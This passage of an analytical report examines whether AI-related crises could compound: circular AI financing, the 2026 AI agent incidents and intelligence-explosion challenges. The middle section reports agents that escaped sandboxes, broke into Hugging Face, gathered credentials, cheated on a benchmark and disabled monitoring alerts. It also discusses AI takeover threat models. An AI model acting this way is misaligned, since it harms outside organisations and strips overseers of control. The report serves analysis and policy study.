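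In November the IMF put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*. This is close to the sum of the shares and debt in the October report, so the total may not have grown much in a month.

### If revenue falls short

Suppose a large AI developer announces that it will earn far less than it needs to pay for the computing it has ordered. In the stress-trigger-crisis model, the stresses would be the debt, the concentration of the industry and the power plants that utilities are building to meet forecast demand. The announcement would be the trigger. The evidence for what would follow is uneven:

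| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending raises demand for power and memory chips | Observed | Data-centre construction; chip output sold years ahead |
| AI borrowing exposes bondholders and private lenders | Observed | Technology companies' growing share of new bonds |
| Bad news about AI lowers the whole stock market | Observed on a small scale | Nvidia's fall in February 2026 pulled down the index |
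| A deep fall in AI shares slows the world economy | Estimated | IMF scenario |
| Lenders with losses cut credit to other borrowers | Conjectured | Happened in 2008, but not yet because of AI |
| Cancelled data centres leave utilities with unneeded plant | Conjectured | Wide range of demand forecasts |
| Utilities' losses then harm lenders further | Conjectured | No direct evidence |

The developer's backers would suffer first. In ordinary trade, a supplier whose customer fails loses sales and may be left with some unpaid bills. In a circular deal, the supplier could also lose the value of its shares in the customer and the money it lent or guaranteed. Jason Wu of the IMF called this kind of damage a "triple whammy", according to Stan.

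Some investors would have to sell as prices fell, especially funds that use borrowed money. Suppose a fund promises twice the market's daily return. It has $100 from its investors, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of technology shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $180. The fund still owes $100, so its investors' money is down to $80. To bring its holdings back to twice that amount, or $160, it must sell $20 of shares. If enough funds do this, prices fall again and they have to sell more. Tom's Hardware points to this danger because funds that magnify the returns of a single company's shares have become more common. But this loop is entirely within finance, so it could cause a financial crisis without causing a polycrisis.

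The IMF estimates that a correction in AI assets could lower world output by 0.4%, investment by 1.3% and consumption by 0.6% by 2028. If the world economy grows by about 3% a year, 0.4% is roughly seven weeks of growth. The IMF adds that debt could make the damage worse. Collins cites a worse outcome, with more than $30 trillion in lost wealth and a global recession. The two numbers are hard to compare because one measures output and the other mostly share prices. The outcome would depend on how much of the lost wealth belonged to people and firms with large debts.

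The crisis would involve electricity too only if the last two links in the table were strong. The first of these has some precedent. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would soon use half of America's electricity, but the share stayed far below half. Power companies also built too many gas plants around that time, and two large owners, NRG and Mirant, went bankrupt in 2003. Bad forecasts were only part of the reason, since wholesale power markets had just been deregulated and Enron's collapse had frightened lenders.

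Some regulators have tried to prevent a repeat. Since 2025 the Ohio utility AEP has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Such contracts should work well when one customer's plans change, but they may fail in a general AI crash.

Suppose a utility builds a plant for a data centre that has agreed to pay $80 million a year, with the same 85% minimum. If demand for AI falls but the data centre's owner stays solvent, the owner must still pay $68 million, and the utility's other customers must cover the remaining $12 million. If the owner goes bankrupt while demand for AI stays high, another company will probably take over the site and pay the full bill. If demand collapses and the owner goes bankrupt, nobody wants the site and the whole $80 million is lost, which is much more than the $12 million total from the two events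 occurring separately.

This is interaction as Bales defines it, and disappointing AI revenue would be a common cause of both problems. It could happen even if the utility's troubles never worsened the banking crisis. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because the utility could sell some of the power to someone else and AEP checks customers' finances before they sign.

A loop back to the lenders seems less likely. Regulators usually let utilities recover the cost of approved infrastructure from their other customers, which protects the utilities' lenders but raises household bills. Spare power stations can lower wholesale electricity prices, and spare memory chips would make phones and computers cheaper. An AI crash could therefore relieve shortages created by the boom, much as the fall in oil prices in late 2008 helped fuel buyers.

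### Ordinary business ties

A reasonable objection is that these connections are ordinary. Every large industry buys electricity, competes for materials and borrows, and carmakers have lent money to their own customers for a century. The biggest AI spenders are also among the most profitable companies in history, unlike many of the internet companies that failed in 2000. Even if their share prices halved, most could repay their debts.

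The spending figures partly support this. FXStreet (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that credit markets will finance more than $1 trillion of data-centre spending through 2028. If the four largest spenders kept their annual spending at the level planned for 2026, they would spend about $2.2 trillion over three years. On these rough numbers, credit would pay for a little under half, and profits and other funds would pay for the rest.

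But according to Financial Express, the IMF links about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt to the AI developers that received money in the 14 deals, and describes these developers as financially weaker than their investors. Some of this debt does not appear on a company's main balance sheet. A loan to a data centre whose only tenant is an AI start-up might therefore be much riskier than Microsoft's bonds.

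The length of the loans also matters, because a data-centre building can last for decades but the chips inside may be out of date in about five years. A company that borrows for fifteen years to buy both could still be paying for the first set of chips when it needs a third.

The IMF does not predict a crisis. It concluded from its latest stress test that banks would "remain broadly resilient" to an energy shock, higher inflation and an AI correction all at once, according to Tom's Hardware. This is some of the best evidence against a polycrisis here, because the test combined shocks from different systems. However, the test covered banks, while much of the new lending comes from bond investors and private funds. Banks lend to some of those funds, so they could still lose money indirectly.

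Asianet Newsable's *IMF Chief Says AI Is Strengthening Global Economy* reports that Erin Browne, an official at the US Treasury, thinks the IMF pays too little attention to AI's potential benefits. The IMF does recognize some benefits. It estimates that AI could raise annual world growth by about half a percentage point for a decade, and it credits AI investment with supporting the world economy while the war in Iran disrupted energy supplies.

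In that respect the boom has dampened another crisis. But in April the IMF warned that a long war might slow AI investment. The world economy would then lose the boom's support while energy was still expensive.

The objection seems mostly right about electricity and chips, where the ties so far look like those of any fast-growing industry. It is weaker for circular financing, because the same few companies supply, invest in and sometimes lend to the same customers. Even there, a crash would most likely cause a financial crisis with some costly effects on utilities. A polycrisis in the institute's sense would also require failures in the electricity system that seriously harm people, such as long blackouts or bills that many households could not pay.

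### A crisis without powerful AI

Disruption of this kind does not require very capable AI. Railway and telecommunications companies ruined many investors before their networks became indispensable, and AI companies could do the same. The danger is that AI will bring in less revenue than lenders expect, and the shortfall would be larger if AI improved more slowly than investors hoped.

Faster progress can also hurt investors. If better methods let companies do the same work with fewer chips, some data centres could lose their value even as AI became more useful. Markets reacted to this risk on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at much lower cost. Nvidia recovered within months as demand for chips kept growing.

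This complicates the case for slowing AI. If fast progress in AI is driving cyberattacks and unemployment, a slowdown should ease both, but it could also cause the fall in revenue that lenders fear. Before slowing AI, it would help a government to find out who has lent money on the assumption that progress would stay fast.

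## The AI agent incidents of 2026

The AI agent incidents of 2026 required very capable systems, whereas a crash in AI investment could happen even if AI turned out to be mediocre. An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or visiting websites. Between April and September, agents from several companies entered or misused computer systems without permission. There were many similar incidents, all involving fast-improving AI, so they are a useful test of whether such incidents make one another worse or only happen around the same time.

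### April to November

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download, grew out of training and testing at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent that OpenAI had set to work alone left a note for other agents in a shared software store. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July agents had made a new message board.

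Many of these agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software, and some searched other companies' computers for the answers. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials. Hugging Face still did not know which AI model was behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff learned OpenAI was responsible when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

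Other disclosures soon followed. Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. The Anadolu Agency said the tests dated back to April. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.

On 4 September, independent researchers described about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* says that by 26 September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents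 had gone too far on their websites. These organisations included four Australian government bodies, among them Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also paused some training. On 20 September an agent at OpenAI escaped again, this time during a training run, and reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models.

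On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

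California sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls the first state lawsuit over the attacks. Eight other states had sued the company in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. By late November, products that people were already using were also causing problems. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private Signal messages, that two xAI agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps at a security company, and that somebody used Google's Gemini agents in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit. Meta described its cases as isolated.

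### Crises, near misses and warning shots

None of these incidents seems to have been a crisis in the Cascade Institute's sense, which requires serious harm to many people in a short time. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

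The larger numbers in the news are poor measures of harm. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. That figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claim. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, but that total could include many trivial ones.

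OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that deleted customers' files and whole working databases without consent. Losing a database can ruin a small business. However, this AI-generated entry in an incident register gives little sense of how many businesses were harmed. The fault also arose in ordinary use of a product, not in a break-in.

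"Near miss" is not quite right for the Hugging Face attack either. The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers, which might have let them plant malicious code in software that many developers download. But they were after the answers to a test, and there is no sign that they came close to planting such code.

The term "warning shot", which both OpenAI and one of the outside investigators use, fits better. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator adds that it "might be the last one we get". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Others may reasonably doubt this forecast. But some scholars define a crisis as a period of high and rising risk that calls for urgent decisions,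 and the summer of 2026 arguably fits that definition.

### Did one incident lead to another?

Within OpenAI, earlier incidents clearly led to later ones. Agents used the message board to share the methods that got them onto the internet. They then took control of part of an application on Modal, a cloud service, broke into Hugging Face and, from 13 to 19 July, attacked OpenAI's own network again. But this chain stayed within computing. A polycrisis requires crises in several systems, and the attacks did not cut off anyone's electricity, wages or medical care.

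There is no comparable chain between companies. Some of Anthropic's tests took place in April, before OpenAI's agents had left their first message. The incidents also happened in different ways. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an employee of the security company Forescout points out that some models exploited flaws to escape, while others used an internet connection that testers had left open by mistake.

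The incidents also look more tightly clustered than they were, because the Hugging Face attack made people search for others, just as better records can make disasters seem to coincide more often. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI is going through about 50 petabytes of data, which will take months. Independent researchers found the wiki posts in September, months after the agents had started writing them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies.

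Computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November show the risk of guessing at causes from timing. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said on television that a technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. These ordinary faults probably inconvenienced far more people than the AI agents had.

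AI capability is the obvious candidate for a shared driver of the agent incidents, since older models could not have found so many unknown flaws, but the conditions of testing also mattered a great deal. OpenAI had removed many of the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when it restored ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, even though their underlying capability had not changed. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on a test it designed after the event, but a difference that large suggests that companies could prevent many such incidents by testing differently, without slowing AI.

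### Many copies of one model

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. Copies of one experimental model carried out most of the break-in.

Homogeneity, one of the three trends in the theory of synchronous failure, helps explain why so many agents misbehaved at once. Copies of a model tend to get stuck on the same tasks, and many of these copies responded by cheating. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

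Connections between the agents then made each discovery much more useful. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. An average of 1.2 agents will know about the flaw without a message board, compared with about 840 with one, because there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will know. Real copies do not search independently. They probably look in many of the same places, which makes it less likely that any of them finds the flaw, but this matters little once one has found it and told the rest.

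However, the copies did not all behave alike, since a model's tendencies only make a behavior more or less likely. Some agents refused to join the attack after reading the message board, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. AFP put the number of participants at nearly 700, so several hundred of the agents using the board did not take part.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considered what might happen if agents running an electricity grid developed their own ways of communicating. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can develop such channels without anyone intending it. It did not show what would happen if they did so in a power grid, where operators would presumably keep more safeguards than OpenAI did for its tests.

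A shared model can also cause many systems to fail even if they don't communicate with each other. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe how an error in a widely used model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They add that separate models may fail together if developers train them on similar data or build them in similar ways. The paper offers a framework and examples but does not measure how often such failures happen.

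*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even if they came from different companies. A hospital and a bank might therefore gain less protection than they expect from choosing different AI suppliers. But wrong answers on a test are much simpler than break-ins, so this evidence bears only indirectly on the events of 2026.

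Developers share suppliers as well as methods. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a test had been accidentally connected to the internet and that the target's made-up name matched a real website's address. A mistake like this in a contractor's standard set-up could produce incidents at several developers without one incident causing another. Correcting the mistake once would then help all of those developers.

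The clearest example of a shared supplier harming many people is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI agents. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI later called in to help with its investigation, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. A few AI models could become a similar weak point if enough essential services come to depend on them.

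### How long the responses took

If responding to one incident leaves staff less able to deal with the next, the incidents interact even if neither causes the other. We might then expect delays to lengthen as incidents accumulate. The dates at OpenAI point the other way:

| Incident | Began | OpenAI noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board and internet access | 12–26 May | Late May, by one team | 5 August |
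| Posts on DSEwiki | By June | Reportedly weeks before disclosure | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Escape during a training run | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |

OpenAI took eight days to notice any sign of the Hugging Face attack. It noticed the September escape within minutes, but California says the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, the response took about four times as long as it should have.

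The improvement may be partly an illusion, because the recent incidents known so far are bound to be the ones that companies found quickly. An incident that began in September and takes five months to discover will not appear in any table until February 2027.

The early delays also have explanations other than overload. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the message board, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Such a failure of communication can happen even in an organisation with plenty of staff. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but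 the wiki incident was not clearly either. OpenAI published its own rules for disclosure on 16 September.

The response still took a lot of work. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety, and says the response significantly delayed its research. Teams at Hugging Face worked around the clock. Much smaller organisations had to respond too. According to Fortune (2026), when DSEwiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed others to a backup page. Fortune (2026) also reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

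OpenAI brought in only three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine about a week of activity. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents at every company, or at least review the findings. If several companies needed this at once, they would compete for a few experts, and a delay in one investigation could leave the cause of another incident in place. Incidents could plausibly interact this way, although there is little sign that they did in 2026.

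Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of attack code. Those filters exist to stop criminals from using AI for hacking, so there was a small but real interaction in which a defence against one AI harm hindered the response to another. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run themselves, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

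### What the pauses show

The pauses are a balancing feedback, because trouble with agents led companies to slow the work that was causing it. According to NDTV, the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe incident OpenAI had found as of early October. Strong amplification should have made later incidents more severe, so this is evidence against strong amplification, but it is provisional while the search of OpenAI's records continues.

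The companies' coping capacity therefore seems to have been adequate for incidents of this size, but the first pause did not prevent the escape on 20 September. More worryingly, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would be the kind of interaction Bales describes, since a failure that disables monitoring makes every later failure harder to catch.

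The pauses were also voluntary and fairly short. A long pause across the industry could cause the revenue shortfall that worries AI's lenders, so companies might resist one. Pausing also requires someone who can stop the system. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

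## Many challenges arriving together in an intelligence explosion

The agent incidents of 2026 were all of one kind, and companies could respond by pausing the work that caused them. An intelligence explosion could bring many kinds of problems within a few years, including some that have little to do with computing, such as deciding who may mine asteroids. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes what such a period might be like. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

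### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts from how much faster the number of AI researchers could grow than the number of human ones, which grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, AI companies were increasing the computation in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of computation go about three times as far. Together, these trends let a company run a model of a given ability at roughly a tenth of the previous year's cost. The stock of chips for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the tenfold fall in cost, this meant that the number of AI "researchers" the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year.

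This matters little while AI does little of the research, but it would soon become important. If AI now contributes 1% as much as people do, at this rate it would contribute a quarter as much as people after one year and six times as much after two.

More research does not bring progress in proportion, because people make the easy discoveries first and because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from growth economics:

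g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level technology has already reached and α is a constant. To make g ten times as high, S has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. After that, A rises ten times as fast as usual, so S has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep g at its new level. Over ten years this multiplies S by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29). In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

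That is an enormous margin, but it depends on thinking largely substituting for experiments. A drug trial takes months however clever its designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance without many experiments, and that AI could design much better ones for the fields that need them. In a footnote, however, they try a different formula, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to wait for sequential experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress by only somewhat more than ten times, even if ideas never get harder to find. They admit that the case then "no longer seems clear". A century of progress in a decade therefore seems possible, but "probably" may be too strong.

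To illustrate an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision. The speedup matters because people would not also think and act ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also compare it to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

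### How fast AI is moving now

AI progress has sped up by some measures since MacAskill and Moorhouse published their argument in March 2025. They cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but it later found a problem in its method that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both give a doubling time of about four months.

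AI is also doing more of the research on AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so outside checks are valuable. One such check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' results.

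Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a chance of roughly 60% that an AI system will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical date for the first general AI system moved from mid-2030 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026, even as measured progress sped up. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

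Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which is a harder test than building one successor. The institute also thinks its median expert is underestimating progress. Overload, though, depends less on when the fast phase starts than on how long it lasts. A five-year explosion would leave officials as little time if it began in 2050 as if it began in 2028, though they would have had longer to prepare.

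### Which challenges affect each other

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, value lock-in, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, disruption to how people reason, abundance, and challenges nobody has thought of yet. Job loss comes up only under concentration of power, because if machines do most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land.

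A grand challenge is a development that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, depending on how people handle it, where 100% is the difference in value between human extinction and an ideal civilisation. This is very different from a crisis, because a treaty that divides up the solar system could meet the definition without hurting anyone for a hundred years.

The list does not show which challenges would make others worse. For six of them, the most plausible main pathways are these:

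| Challenge | Main pathway | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged public reasoning | Common stress | Voters, health officials and generals all need reliable information |
| Job loss | Domino effect | Lost wages reduce tax revenue and leave workers with less power over governments |
| Concentration of power | Feedback | Wealth buys political influence, which protects the wealth and adds to it |
| New weapons | Feedback | One country's weapons push its rivals to arm faster, which alarms the first country |
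| AI takeover | Domino effect | Armies and ministries that already run on AI leave a hostile system less to seize |
| Status of digital minds | Coincidence in time | A new virus or a lost job does not make it harder to say whether a program can suffer |

Few of these judgements about mechanisms have much direct evidence behind them, and some could change with the details. For example, an arms race is a feedback loop, but a small group could release an engineered virus without a rival provoking it.

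MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, but they worry that people could become so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice. This would be especially harmful in their scenario, because officials would need good AI advice to keep up.

The arms race is unusual because it can speed up the AI progress that drives it. Suppose one country is close to building a missile defence that would let it strike first without fear of retaliation. Its rivals might attack before the defence is ready, or they might try to catch up by pouring money into AI and skipping safety tests. Frightened governments may well speed up AI in this way, whereas a failed harvest does not worsen the drought that caused it. This feedback makes it harder to test whether AI progress is a common cause of the crises by holding its pace constant, since some of that pace would be an effect of the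 crises.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people are likely to use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, since an AI system with powerful human helpers has an easier task. That supports a domino effect in which the concentration of power leads to AI takeover. But a single very capable system might also escape human control in a healthy society, without any earlier crisis.

The question of digital minds is whether some AI systems have interests that people should respect and, if so, what rights they should have. It would arise at the same time as the other challenges only because the same progress in AI causes it. But its possible solutions strongly affect the other challenges. A right to own property and make contracts might give AI systems less reason to seize power, but it would also give them more means to do so. Concern for their welfare could rule out some methods developers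 use to control them.

Other solutions can worsen other problems too. If governments merged all advanced AI development into one project, companies would no longer have to cut corners on safety to win a race, but whoever ran the project could become dangerously powerful. Surveillance that catches bioterrorists also helps dictators find dissidents. A diagram with arrows from crisis to crisis would miss these conflicts, because they arise when the remedy for one problem worsens another. An official who solved each challenge separately could still make things worse, even if the challenges were unrelated.

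Abundance works in the opposite direction. As people grow richer, they usually spend a larger share of their income on safety, and a government that expects enormous growth has less reason to fight for a larger share of the total. Abundance could also fund support for people who lose their jobs, if the owners of the machines share the gains.

### When timing alone is enough

Even unconnected challenges can overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. Suppose ten challenges each need two years of attention from the same institution, or 20 years in total. If they are spread over 50 years, the institution faces an average of 0.4 challenges at a time (20/50). If they all arrive within five years, the average is 4 (20/5).

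An institution that can handle two challenges at once copes easily in the first case and fails in the second. If, in the second case, a new challenge arrives every six months, the institution starts on the first two immediately, but the third waits a year and the tenth waits four. If the tenth is a treaty on autonomous weapons, armies may have bought the weapons by then.

The comparison changes little if challenges arrive at random. If they keep arriving at the slow rate, more than two are in progress less than 1% of the time, compared with about 76% of the time at the fast rate.

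In this calculation, the challenges compete for the same people, but none makes another more likely or harder to solve. By Bales's arithmetic, the result would still count as interaction, because the institution could have dealt with each challenge on its own and the harm comes from having them together. But the remedies differ from those for a chain of crises. A government would have to spread the challenges out, reduce the work each one needs, or hire more people. Cutting the links between finance and energy, or between energy and food, would not help.

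The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the challenges were spread over ten years instead of five, the average would be exactly two, which is the institution's limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some problems can wait. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably come late, when much better AI may be available to help with it. If four of the ten challenges could wait until after the five years, the average would fall from 4 to 2.4, still above the limit.

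### Do the framework's premises hold?

In the theory of synchronous failure, stresses build up slowly and fairly predictably. In an intelligence explosion, the input to AI might be quite predictable, since the computation used in the largest training runs has grown steadily since about 2010, but its consequences are much harder to foresee. GPT-4, released in 2023, had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training computation of GPT-2, released four years earlier. No one could have predicted from that increase that GPT-4 would answer questions about law. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people in 1925 could not have predicted many of the main problems of the next century.

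Institutions are the slow part of their scenario. If technology moves ten times as fast while a parliament works as it always has, the ratio of stress to coping capacity rises. The parliament is no less capable than before, so someone looking for signs of institutional decay might find none.

The framework also treats systems as distinct. An intelligence explosion fits this well in one way, because many of the challenges would not be about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. Missile defence, space law and the rights of digital minds call for different experts. But the hardest decisions would all go to the same few people, such as heads of government and the leaders of AI companies, so the challenges could still compete for their attention. These people might also all take advice from the same few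 AI models, and a flaw in that advice would weaken the response to all the challenges at once.

Tooze tied the remaining premise, that there is no single fix, to the absence of a single cause. Here there is a single cause, AI, and slowing it would relieve nearly everything on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss three ways to do this, each with a serious drawback. A leading country could build a large enough lead to let it slow down, but the lead would itself concentrate power. Governments could require safety tests before release, but without an international agreement this would mainly help the countries that refused. Or companies could make easy improvements to algorithms now, leaving fewer for AI to find later and making the fastest phase less extreme. This last option would speed up AI progress now in order to slow it later, and it could not be undone if the idea turned out to be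 wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote partly to argue against another single fix that some people hope for, which is to build superintelligent AI that does what people want and then ask it to solve everything else. Some challenges would arrive before such an AI did, and some opportunities would be gone by then. For example, the United States and China could each promise now to share power if they win the race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, but once one country has won, it has little reason to make the offer.

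### If change outruns comprehension

Bales's argument assumes that there is no sudden transformation. It may apply to much of the scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because a century of progress in a decade is slower than the sudden change he excludes. It would apply less well if the fastest phase compressed decades of progress into a few months.

In that case, two of his four ways for harm to weaken society would matter much less. Inequality takes years to produce a frustrated elite and a movement behind it. The inaction of the rich would make less difference, because even well-informed people who wanted to act would not know what to do. Officials and engineers would become more exhausted, but mainly because of the pace, whether or not the harms affected each other. People would also be badly informed even without disinformation, because what they had learned last month would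 be out of date.

INTERACTION, Bales's claim that the harms are much worse together, would matter less, because very rapid change could weaken society directly, whereas his argument needs several harms to do so. His conclusion might still become more likely. People who can't follow events have a strong reason to hand decisions to AI, and Bales lists the speed of AI decisions among the reasons they might not be able to take control back.

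He adds in a footnote that his assumptions could be worth making even if they hold only for a short time, because getting through that time well may be important. This seems the most durable part of his case. Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when change becomes too fast to follow could still be in charge when it ends. If a polycrisis in the slower period had already concentrated power or discredited elections, there might be no later chance to repair the damage.

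### *Converging Risks*

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, looks at AI alongside older dangers in *Converging Risks* (2026). The paper draws on workshops about biological weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear war and the military use of AI. More than 300 people attended them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped run the workshops and paid for the work.

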